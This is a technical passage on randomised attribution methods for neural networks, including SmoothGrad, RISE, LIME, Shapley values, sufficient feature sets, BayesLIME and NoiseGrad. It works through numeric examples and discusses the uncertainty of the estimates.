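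How much this matters depends on the network. Along any single direction fixed in advance, the noise moves the input by only about 0.15. If a network depended on just a few directions, noise in the others would barely affect it. But training on photographs does little to constrain a network's behavior in directions along which photographs never vary, and SmoothGrad averages gradients taken at inputs that the noise has moved in those directions.

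Mehrpanah and colleagues tracked predictive entropy as they increased the noise. Predictive entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. It is zero for a completely certain prediction and reaches ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally likely. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, entropy rose at first and then fell, so the network became more confident about images that were mostly noise. The fall suggests a problem, since one would expect entropy to climb towards its maximum as the image disappears. On Food101, a dataset of food photographs, entropy levelled off instead of falling.

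They suggest that this happens because the noise exceeds anything in the training data and because it makes the input values larger, which also makes the network's scores larger. Large scores produce confident predictions. With two classes and scores of 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling both scores changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, although the input contains no new evidence for either class.

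The maps also looked worse past this point, so Mehrpanah and colleagues set their maximum noise level just before it and called that level σ = 1. Their σ = 0.5 therefore means half of this maximum and is not directly comparable with the 0.1 to 0.2 of Smilkov and colleagues. For SpectralLens and the similarity rule, Mehrpanah and colleagues also mixed the image with the noise instead of adding noise to it, so the image fades as the noise grows. This keeps the input values from growing, but it centres the noisy copies on a faded version of the image. At σ = 0.5, they average gradients around an image at half its original strength.

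## Random masks and random replacements

RISE, LIME and Shapley values remove some features completely and leave the others unchanged, rather than adding a little noise to every feature. The choice of which features to remove is random, and in some versions so are the values that replace them.

One example is a model f that takes a majority vote among three bits, outputting 1 if at least two of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1), f outputs 1. For now, removing a bit means setting it to 0.

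### Three averages over random subsets

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average score of the masked image, given that the mask leaves that pixel visible:

RISEᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) | Mᵢ = 1].

The mask M is a random list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the image by it pixel by pixel. If each bit of the vote stays visible with probability 0.5, every bit gets an attribution of 0.75, the probability that at least one of the other two is visible. A fourth bit that did not affect the model's output would get 0.5, the average score over all masks. Only the differences between pixels in a RISE map are therefore meaningful.

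The masks that Petsiuk and colleagues use are coarser than the formula suggests. They draw a small grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, and shift it by a random amount. Hiding pixels independently could disrupt the network, since slight pixel changes can shift its scores a lot, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. A 7 by 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, compared with 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ masks for the separate pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Because neighbouring pixels are hidden or shown together, an irrelevant pixel next to an important one also gets a high value.

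LIME's linear fit, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), usually treats words or patches of an image as the features. With x_M for the input that keeps only the parts where M is 1, LIME chooses an intercept b and weights w to minimise

E[π(M) (f(x_M) − b − w·M)²] + a penalty on complicated explanations.

The factor π(M) weights each mask M by distance from the original. C-LIME omits both this weighting and the penalty. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting LIME involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

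Without the penalty and the distance weights, and with independent masks, the fitted weight of a feature is the average output when it is present minus the average output when it is absent, which is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the vote. Distance weights change the result in much the same way as σ does for SmoothGrad. If π shrinks by a factor of four for every missing bit, the fit is the same as an unweighted one in which each bit stays with probability 0.8, and each weight falls to 0.32. As π favours nearly complete copies more strongly, the weights approach zero, because removing one bit from a unanimous vote changes nothing.

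For a Shapley value, the random object is an order. The features join one at a time in a uniformly random order, and each receives the average change in output at the moment it joins:

φᵢ = E[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features that joined before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only S is present. In the vote, the second bit to join always tips the result, so each bit gets 1/3. The values add up to 1, the change in output between no bits and all three.

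One can also get the Shapley value from independent masks by drawing the probability p of keeping a feature uniformly between 0 and 1. For the vote, the mean output with the feature present minus the mean output with it absent is 2p(1 − p), which averages to 1/3 over p. RISE fixes p, LIME's distance weights shift it, and the Shapley value averages over all its values, much as SpectralLens averages over σ.

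| Method | What is random | Value of each bit |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, p = 0.5 | Mask | 0.75 |
| LIME, p = 0.5, no weights or penalty | Mask | 0.50 |
| LIME, weight falls fourfold per missing bit | Mask | 0.32 |
| Shapley value | Order of joining | 0.33 |

### Is a mask a finite difference?

To fit RISE and occlusion into their three-part scheme, Mehrpanah and colleagues rewrite the explainer as a scaled finite difference. They start from E[α f(x̃)], where α is the mask and x̃ the masked image. They add and subtract α f(x), then multiply and divide by x̃ − x, which gives

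E[α (x̃ − x) Δf] + E[α] f(x), with Δf = (f(x̃) − f(x)) / (x̃ − x).

If every pixel has the same chance of being visible, the last term is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the map.

The division is undefined for the copies that RISE counts, those that keep pixel i, because x̃ᵢ then equals xᵢ and the denominator is zero. When RISE hides the pixel, αᵢ is zero and the copy doesn't count. Another appendix of the same paper gives the explainer as α(α − 1)Δ, which is zero for every mask made of zeros and ones. RISE's enlarged masks also contain values in between, but the formula gives half-dimmed pixels the most weight and fully visible pixels none.

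For independent masks, the conclusion can be rescued with a different argument. Write E₁ and E₀ for the average score with pixel i visible and hidden. The overall average is pE₁ + (1 − p)E₀, so

RISEᵢ = E₁ = (overall average) + (1 − p)(E₁ − E₀).

The difference E₁ − E₀ is a finite difference in one pixel, averaged over random states of the others. It is also the pixel's weight in LIME without the penalty and the distance weights, so that form of LIME ranks features exactly as RISE does. This result for masks parallels continuous LIME's agreement with SmoothGrad. Covert and colleagues likewise reduce RISE to the mean prediction when a pixel is included, ignoring the enlargement of the masks.

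Mehrpanah and colleagues go further and say that these methods estimate the gradient. But the step from a pixel's full value to zero is too long to give the gradient. In the two-sine model at (1, π/20), the gradient is (0.54, 0), but unmasking the first feature raises the output by 0.84 and unmasking the second raises it by 0.20. At (1, π/10), the slope in the second feature is −2, but unmasking it doesn't change the output. At the origin, both features are already zero, so masking them has no effect. Masking a black pixel with black has no effect either.

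They also attribute the low-pass filtering to the masks' low resolution, but resolution concerns detail across the image, not frequency in their sense. Fast waves have a limited effect because the step is long. For a wave of height h and frequency k, the difference is h sin(kxᵢ), which never exceeds h however steep the wave is.

### What fills the gap

Zero is only one possible replacement. If a fair coin replaces each missing bit of the vote, the output is 1 with probability 1/2 when no bits are present, so each Shapley value drops from 1/3 to 1/6.

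Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions of v(S), and describe this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution:

- Fixed baseline: the missing features take the values of a reference input.
- Marginal replacement: the missing features come from a random example, drawn without regard to the features that remain. Much of the literature calls this "interventional".
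- Conditional replacement: the missing features come from the distribution of the data given the features that remain. The usual name is "observational".

Marginal and conditional replacement agree when the features are independent. They are hardest to reconcile when x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the model depends only on x1, so that f(x1, x2) = x1. In this example, both features have mean 0 and the input being explained is (1, 1).

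| Features present | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are (1, 0) with marginal replacement and (0.5, 0.5) with conditional replacement. Under conditional replacement, x2 gets 0.5 because if x2 is 1, x1 must also be 1. x2 gets credit even if it is not an exact copy of x1. For example, it gets 0.45 if both features are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9.

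The model g(x1, x2) = 101 x1 − 100 x2 gives the same output as f on every input that can occur. Conditional replacement evaluates a model only on such inputs, so it again gives (0.5, 0.5). Marginal replacement gives (101, −100), which correctly describes g's formula but relies on inputs that never occur. Conditional attributions are the same for any two models that agree on the data, while marginal attributions can differ greatly. Which method is more suitable depends on whether anyone will change x1 without changing x2.

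### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) name the two aims and argue that the choice between them should depend on the application.

Defenders of marginal replacement object that the conditional version credits features the model doesn't use. They propose the Dummy axiom, which requires a value of zero for any feature that never affects the output. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, marginal replacement gives βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so an unused feature, which has βᵢ = 0, gets zero.

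Defenders of conditional replacement object that marginal draws create impossible inputs, such as a tall adult with the weight of a baby. A model's output on such inputs is an accidental result of its training. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, add that the usual guarantees of machine learning apply only to inputs like the training data. They also say that adversaries have fooled LIME and SHAP (a popular family of methods for computing Shapley values), partly because the perturbed inputs differ from real ones.

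Chen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Marginal replacement gave BMI no importance, but conditional replacement gave it some and lowered the importance of the others. Adding an unused column to the explanation thus changes the conditional attributions of the columns the model uses. This seems a drawback, but it can also be useful. If a bank removes a protected characteristic from its model but keeps close substitutes, a conditional attribution for the missing characteristic would reveal the dependence. Chen and colleagues concede that a plain correlation analysis might also find it.

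They then tested each method in a setting that suits it. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their means in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, because setting feature i to its mean in a linear model lowers the log odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is its marginal Shapley value. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others, but earning more may well change a person's bank accounts and debts.

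In a biology experiment, they took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones, because the conditional values gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped somewhat arbitrarily. Marginal values recovered about as many when they replaced the Lasso with Elastic Net, a linear model that shares coefficients among correlated genes. This took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours.

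They conclude that most uses of explanation aim to explain the model and call for marginal replacement. That seems right when the goal is to learn what the model computes. But the objection about impossible inputs remains, because an attribution that mostly reflects the model's behaviour on such inputs can be accurate and still useless to someone who will never encounter them.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) determines which inputs are reachable by setting a feature, rather than conditioning on it, and letting the effects spread to the features it causes. In the copy example, if x1 causes x2, setting x2 does not change x1, so x2 gets 0. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 also sets x1, and the two split the credit. If a hidden factor drives both, x2 again gets 0, and in general the causal values in this case equal the marginal ones. The method needs a causal diagram, which users often lack.

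*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between conditional and marginal replacement a source of controversy, and places several papers on the opposite side from where Chen and colleagues place them. The terminology is also confusing, and SHAP adds to the confusion. According to Chen and colleagues, the original SHAP paper defines the values with conditional replacement and then approximates them with marginal replacement.

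### Enough features to keep the prediction

Instead of dividing credit, one can ask which features would be enough to secure the prediction. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, fix a set S of bits at their actual values and replace the rest with fair coin tosses. The set is δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ:

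P(f(Y) = f(x) | Y_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

The explanation is then the smallest δ-relevant set. For the vote at (1, 1, 1), the probabilities are as follows.

| Bits fixed at 1 | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |

With δ = 0.7, one bit is enough, and with δ = 0.9 it takes two. Any two bits work, so there are three equally good explanations, whereas the Shapley value gave a single explanation with equal shares. The 0.75 for one bit equals its RISE value because hiding a 1 with probability 0.5 is equivalent to setting it by a fair coin toss.

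Fixing more features can make the output less likely to stay the same. For example, a model that outputs 1 if x1 is 1 or x2 is 0 will output 1 at the input (1, 1). If both features are replaced with uniformly random bits, the output stays 1 with probability 0.75. Fixing x2 at 1 lowers this to 0.5, because the output is then 1 only if x1 is 1.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) restates the threshold as a limit on distortion, which is half the expected squared change in output. A set is δ-relevant if its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2. Fixing one bit of the vote gives a distortion of 0.125. This definition also applies to models with continuous outputs.

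Wang and colleagues use conditional replacement instead of coin tosses, and call the probability that the classification stays the same the *same-decision probability*. Their sufficient explanation is the set of at most k features with the highest expected prediction, which is the average score over conditional completions. If sets tie, they pick the one whose values are most common in the data. Their algorithm could also search for the smallest set above a threshold, but they don't use it that way.

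They prefer the expected prediction because the same-decision probability treats a score just above the cut-off like a score of 0.99, and because it is much harder to compute. The two are still connected. If T is the cut-off and U the highest score possible with the chosen features fixed, then

same-decision probability ≥ (expected prediction − T) / (U − T).

To see why, note that completions that change the decision score below T and all others score at most U. With an expected prediction of 0.8, T = 0.5 and U = 1, the decision survives in at least 60 percent of completions. (Wang and colleagues print a strict inequality, which fails for the vote with two bits fixed, where both sides equal 1.)

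A method that maximises the expected prediction leaves out features that count against the predicted class, because including them lowers the average. The selected set may therefore have an expected prediction of 0.9 for an input that the model scored at only 0.6. Such a set shows which features support the decision but not how close the decision was.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, which looks for a sufficient set by sampling local perturbations. On 50 images of handwritten threes and fives, they set Anchors to require a probability of at least 0.95, but its sets averaged only 0.66 when the missing pixels came from a learned model of the data. Their sets of the same size averaged 0.86, and their sets of ten pixels averaged 0.99. The comparison favours their method, which was optimised for the distribution used in the scoring, so it mainly shows that a guarantee under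 one replacement distribution doesn't carry over to another. On census data with 11 features, Anchors averaged 0.98 and their sets of nearly the same size averaged 0.97.

In the census data, sets that guaranteed the prediction for every completion had 4.3 features on average, whereas sets of two features preserved it with an average probability of 0.95. This probability had a standard deviation of 0.08 across inputs, so some individual explanations were presumably much weaker.

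When x2 is a copy of x1, x2 alone is sufficient under conditional replacement for a model that uses only x1, and it ties with x1 in both size and likelihood. The explanation may therefore consist of a feature the model never uses.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly, but sampling can approximate them because they are averages. Finding a smallest set instead requires searching over candidate sets. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP when δ is at least 0.5 and below 1. The NP part comes from the number of candidate sets, and the PP part from counting the completions that keep the output.

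If a small error in δ is acceptable, sampling solves the counting problem but not the search problem. Even then, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Returning all d features is already within a factor of d, so a fast algorithm can guarantee little improvement on that in the worst case.

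Later work extends the result to more practical models. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves a similar limit for ReLU networks, both for random completions and for a fixed baseline. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) rules out any bounded approximation for neural networks and tree ensembles, again unless P = NP. This holds even with a single baseline, so a simpler replacement distribution doesn't make the search easy.

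The smallest set is hard to find even for decision trees, which are often considered interpretable. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) showed that the problem for trees is in NP and conjectured that it is NP-complete. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) summarises these results and adds that, under a similar assumption, the exact size of the smallest set cannot be computed efficiently even for a linear model.

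*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives fast algorithms for a weaker goal, finding a set from which no single feature can be dropped. They cover decision trees and several other classifiers. Dropping two features at once might still work, because removing a feature can raise the probability. The hardness results all concern worst cases. The beam search of Wang and colleagues, which extends the most promising sets one feature at a time, ran in under a minute per image for small sets, though with no guarantee that it found the best one.

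### Masking tokens and adding noise to embeddings

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector called an embedding. Words have no natural zero value and can't be shifted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so an explanation method must either replace whole tokens or add noise to their embeddings.

Token masking assumes that the model's output on the altered text shows how the model would behave without the word. Deleting the word also shifts every later word and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. A special mask token preserves the positions, but only models trained with this token have learned to treat it as missing information. Other models' output may change because the token is unfamiliar.

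Drawing a replacement from a second language model is a form of conditional replacement that keeps the text natural. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a high probability after the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the second model replaces "Eiffel" with "Eiffel" in 70 percent of draws, those draws change nothing, and the average drop in the probability of "Paris" is only 30 percent of the average drop from the other draws. A predictable word therefore looks unimportant for the same reason that the copied feature shared its credit.

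Adding noise to embeddings makes SmoothGrad possible for text, but assumes that the model's behaviour between word embeddings is informative about its behaviour on them. Suppose that an embedding has 4,096 entries, the nearest other word is at distance 1, and the noise has σ = 0.02 per entry. A noisy embedding is then typically 1.28 from its own word, which is farther away than the neighbour. Yet it is almost never closer to the neighbour than to its own word, because that would take a move of 0.5 towards the neighbour, which is 25 standard deviations. The noise therefore samples points that belong to no word, whereas masking at least tests the model on texts that someone could type. The all-zero embedding that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests as a baseline also belongs to no word.

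## Estimating the expectation and stating its uncertainty

The averages in the previous sections run over more noise vectors, masks or orderings than anyone could try, so people estimate them from a sample. Agarwal and colleagues use separate symbols for the SmoothGrad expectation and for the average over a finite set of noisy copies of the input. The two are easy to confuse because both are usually called SmoothGrad.

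### How many copies are enough

Let vᵢ be the variance of feature i's random attribution, which VarGrad reports. The mean of n independent copies has variance vᵢ/n, so its standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate from run to run) is √(vᵢ/n). For the ReLU unit at x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2, v stays at 0.213 however many copies we draw, while the standard error falls from 0.065 with 50 copies to 0.0065 with 5,000. Each additional decimal place of precision therefore requires a hundred times as many copies.

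SmoothGrad already computes the n gradients, so their sample variance gives a standard error for every pixel with almost no extra computation. Estimating this error is perhaps the least controversial use of VarGrad.

With 50 copies, a typical 95 percent interval for the ReLU unit runs from 0.56 to 0.82. This interval is for the slope of the smoothed model, so it need not contain the model's actual gradient at x, which is 1. More copies cannot remove the extra noise that *AdaptGrad* traces to out-of-range samples, because that noise is part of the quantity being estimated.

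A running average that has stopped changing is weak evidence of precision. In the ReLU example, the 257th copy changes the mean by at most about 0.003, while the standard error is still 0.029. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped when their estimates changed by no more than 0.005. A rule like this doesn't guarantee an error that small unless it compares estimates many copies apart.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses far fewer copies, averaging 20 with σ = 0.1. At those settings, the exact mean gradient of the two-sine model is (1.00, 1.21), and the standard error of the second entry is 0.20. About one run in seven would rank the two features in the wrong order.

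The standard error can be badly wrong. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 100 on 1 percent of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 1, but in about 60 percent of samples of 50 copies, every gradient is 0, so the estimate and its standard error are both 0.

### Estimating from outputs alone

Stein's identity gives the same mean without gradients, by averaging f(x + ε) ε/σ², but this estimator has a larger variance. The table gives the standard deviation of a single copy's contribution for the ReLU unit at x = 0.1.

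| σ | Exact mean | Gradient | Output times noise | Same, after subtracting f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 2.45 | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.1 | 1.41 |

At σ = 0.2, it takes about 456 outputs to match the precision of 50 gradients. As σ shrinks, the gradient becomes nearly constant across copies, but the error of the output-only estimate grows because the estimate multiplies f(x) by a random number of size 1/σ. Subtracting f(x) from every output before the multiplication removes this growth wherever the function is continuous. Near a jump, the error still grows because the difference in output doesn't shrink with σ.

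Subtraction does not stop the variance from growing with the number of features. For a linear model with gradient g, the output-only estimate for feature i has a variance of |g|² + gᵢ² per copy, where |g|² is the sum of all the squared slopes. With 150,528 pixels of equal slope, it takes about 150,000 copies to bring the standard error down to the size of one slope, while a single gradient computation gives the exact answer.

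Output sampling therefore makes most sense for models with jumps, few features or no accessible gradient. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) extends it to any noise with an absolutely continuous density, which roughly means one without jumps. The factor ε/σ² becomes −p′(ε)/p(ε), where p is the density. This covers Laplace noise, where the factor is ±√2/σ, but not uniform noise, whose density drops abruptly to zero at the edges.

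The gradients computed for SmoothGrad can also be used to estimate second derivatives. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues) applies Stein's identity to them to estimate how pairs of features interact in the smoothed model. Before smoothing, a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. However, the factor of 1/σ² appears again. For the ReLU unit, the second derivative of the smoothed model is 1.76, and an estimate from 50 copies has a standard error of 0.44, or 25 percent, compared with 9 percent for the first derivative.

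### An interval for every pixel

A 95 percent interval fails to contain its target 5 percent of the time. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so even if every interval has exactly 95 percent coverage, about 7,500 of them will miss their targets on average.

That average holds whether or not the errors of different pixels are related. When the errors are related, the misses cluster. If one unit deep in the network happens to be active in too many of the copies, every pixel that feeds it gets an error from the same source, and the misses may look like a meaningful shape.

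The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among all the values. It replaces the usual 1.96 standard errors with about 5.1, which makes each interval 2.6 times as wide. Restoring the original width requires nearly seven times as many copies. With the correction, all 150,528 intervals are right together at least 95 percent of the time if the Gaussian approximation holds. That is doubtful so far into the tails with only 50 copies. Someone who only wants to know whether the dog's head matters more than the background can avoid most of these problems by choosing the two regions in advance and computing one interval for the difference.

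### Taking the average inside the network

Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* that users of SmoothGrad draw few samples because each one requires computing a full gradient. Their method, SmoothDiff, decomposes the expected Jacobian (the table of derivatives of each of a layer's outputs with respect to each of its inputs) across the network and targets only the nonlinear parts. They report a speed-up of more than two orders of magnitude.

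A ReLU network with two hidden layers shows why such a decomposition is attractive. By the chain rule, its gradient is a product:

∇f = w₃ᵀ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector w₃ hold the trained weights, which are fixed. The noise affects only D₁ and D₂, which are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The natural shortcut is to replace D₁ and D₂ with their means, whose diagonal entries are the probabilities that the units are on, and then compute the product once.

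A weighted sum of Gaussian noise is Gaussian, so a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b is on with probability exactly Φ((w·x + b)/(σ|w|)), where |w| is the length of w. The inputs to later layers are not Gaussian, so their probabilities need either samples or an approximation. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), an unreviewed working draft by an entrant in a contest on estimating mean ReLU activations, passes moments such as the mean and variance through the network analytically. It reports a mean squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the final layer's mean activations, but does not estimate gradients.

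The shortcut is exact with one hidden layer, but with two it requires the mean of a product to equal the product of the means, which fails when units in different layers tend to switch together. For example, suppose the first layer computes h = max(0, x) and the second max(0, h − 0.1). At x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2, the first unit is on with probability 0.69 and the second with probability 0.50. The second unit is on only when the first is, so the true mean gradient is 0.50, but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.35.

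More sampling within each layer does not reduce this error. In the example, SmoothGrad's standard error falls below it after 11 copies. But the two units in the example are about as dependent as units can be, and in a wide layer the dependence may well be weaker or partly cancel, so the example does not show how large the error is in practice. That could be estimated by comparing the shortcut with a very long SmoothGrad run on the same images.

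*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also avoids repeated random evaluations by softening each on/off decision with a closed formula. Its method, Semantic Pullbacks, is based on an intuition related to SmoothGrad's but does not estimate the same mean, so distance from the SmoothGrad mean would not be a fair test of it. The paper also combines the softened decisions with input noise.

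### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, attach uncertainty to LIME and to KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also fits a weighted linear model. They call the results BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Their starting point is a statistical model of the black box's output y on an altered copy z:

y = w·z + e, with e drawn from N(0, s²/π(z)).

Here π(z) is the copy's proximity weight, and the error e is the misfit between the linear surrogate and the black box. Nearby copies have a large π(z), so the surrogate is expected to fit them more closely. The weights w have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s², and s² has a scaled inverse chi-squared prior that Slack and colleagues make almost flat.

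With Z for the matrix of copies, Π for the diagonal matrix of their proximities and Y for the outputs, the posterior for w given s² is Gaussian, with mean ŵ and covariance s²V:

V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹, ŵ = V ZᵀΠY.

In Slack and colleagues' formulation, the mean ŵ equals the ordinary LIME estimate, and the method adds a credible interval, a range that contains the weight with a stated posterior probability. In one example from COMPAS, a dataset about rearrest, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, but with 2,000 copies the defendant's sex clearly ranked first.

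The user can also choose the precision and work out the number of queries. If features are present or absent with equal probability, each has a variance of 1/4, and a weight's posterior variance after N copies is about 4s²/(π̄N), where π̄ is the average proximity. Setting 1.96 posterior standard deviations equal to the desired W gives

N = 4s² × 1.96² / (π̄W²).

The procedure draws a small number of seed copies, estimates s² and π̄ from them, and subtracts the number of seeds from N. In this formula, W is the distance from the centre of the interval to its edge, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. Making the full interval W wide takes four times as many copies.

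For images of the digit 4, with 200 seed copies, the required number of copies ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and reached 20,000 at tighter ones. A fixed default would therefore be wasteful for some images and far too small for others. Using the predicted number gave a precision close to the target.

Slack and colleagues then reduced the number of queries by favouring the copies about which the current surrogate is least certain. On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, the measure of fit settled within a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling. When the black box isn't linear, the best linear fit depends on which copies go into it, so favouring some copies could have shifted the answer. They checked for such a shift and found none.

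The 95 percent intervals were tested by fitting surrogates on 100 copies and counting how often the intervals contained the weights from a fit on 10,000 copies. The models being explained were random forests for COMPAS and German credit records, and image networks for MNIST and four ImageNet classes. Coverage ranged from 91.4 to 97.2 percent for BayesLIME and from 87.9 to 98.4 percent for BayesSHAP, so BayesSHAP was somewhat overconfident in some cases.

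Coverage is good in this setting partly because the features are on/off. The error e is not really random, because the same copy always gives the same output, and the misfit may be larger in some regions than in others. This does not matter when features are on or off with equal probability and there are no proximity weights, because every copy is then equally far from the average of each feature. With continuous noise it can matter a great deal. For example, when a line is fitted to f(x) = x² around x = 0 with Gaussian noise, the distant copies have both the largest misfit and the most influence on the slope. The slope's true sampling variance is five times what the standard formula gives, so with many copies a nominal 95 percent interval contains the best slope, zero, only 62 percent of the time.

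The "true" weight in the coverage test is a better-estimated surrogate weight. Whether a linear surrogate describes the black box at all is another matter, and the majority vote from the previous section shows how far apart the two questions can be. With equal proximities, the best linear fit to the vote has an intercept of −0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each bit:

| Bits present | Vote | Linear fit |
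|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 |

By the formula above, 96 random masks are enough to estimate each weight to within 0.1. A million masks make the interval very narrow, but the surrogate is still off by 0.25 on every possible input.

Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty of the weights goes to zero while the error term converges to the bias of the linear model. They also report the error term, as the probability density of zero misfit. When they used this density to choose explanations of handwritten digits and hid the top-ranked parts, 31 participants misread 30.7 percent of the digits, compared with 25.7 percent for explanations chosen by LIME's own fidelity score. So the misfit estimate is somewhat informative, but a user who looks only at the interval around each weight will not see it.

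### Noise in the weights

All the uncertainty so far concerns one fixed network. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström et al., 2021) leaves the input unchanged, multiplies each weight of the network by an independent Gaussian factor with mean 1, and averages the maps of the resulting networks. FusionGrad also adds SmoothGrad's input noise, and uses half the usual level of each kind of noise.

They set the weight noise to remove about 5 percent of the network's accuracy advantage over chance. For example, a ten-class network with 90 percent accuracy would fall to 86 percent. They find ten samples of each kind of noise enough.

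One test used handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so the evidence for the class could only be in the digit. The localization score was 0.73 for the plain gradient, 0.83 for both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, and 0.84 for FusionGrad. A faithfulness score ranged from 0.34 for the gradient to 0.37 for FusionGrad, a small difference compared with its spread of about 0.15. Max-sensitivity improved the most, falling from 0.076 for the gradient to 0.059 for SmoothGrad, 0.022 for NoiseGrad and 0.015 for FusionGrad.

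Noise in the weights cannot replace noise in the input. Multiplying a first-layer weight by a random factor affects the unit in the same way as multiplying the pixel by that factor, so a black pixel with value zero gets no noise. For the unit max(0, wx) at x = 0.1, the kink stays at x = 0 however the noise changes a positive w, so the NoiseGrad mean is about 1, whereas the SmoothGrad mean is 0.69.

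Bykov and colleagues describe their noisy networks as samples from a tempered Bayes posterior, a deliberately widened distribution over the weights that fit the training data. They call the multiplicative noise a crude approximation to this posterior. Since the 5 percent rule sets the width, the spread of the maps reflects how much accuracy the user was willing to lose and is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty about the weights.

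### Maps from retrained networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured the variation directly by training 30 networks of each type from different random starting weights. For each image, they computed the mean map and the standard deviation of each pixel across the networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the norm of the mean map divided by the norm of the standard deviation map. The results below are for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

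| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Only GradCAM, which uses the network's coarse internal activations, has a ratio above 1. A ratio of 0.589 means that roughly a quarter of a typical map's squared length is common to all the networks, even though the ResNet-18s all had accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 percent. Adding input noise to Integrated Gradients did not raise the ratio here, but on CIFAR-10 it raised it slightly for all three architectures. The comparison is approximate because Woerl and colleagues used only 50 images for SmoothGrad.

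The low ratios also slightly overstate how much the maps have in common. The average of 30 unrelated noise maps is not exactly zero, so maps with nothing in common would still score about 1/√30, or 0.18. SHAP's lowest score, 0.252 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, is not far above that.

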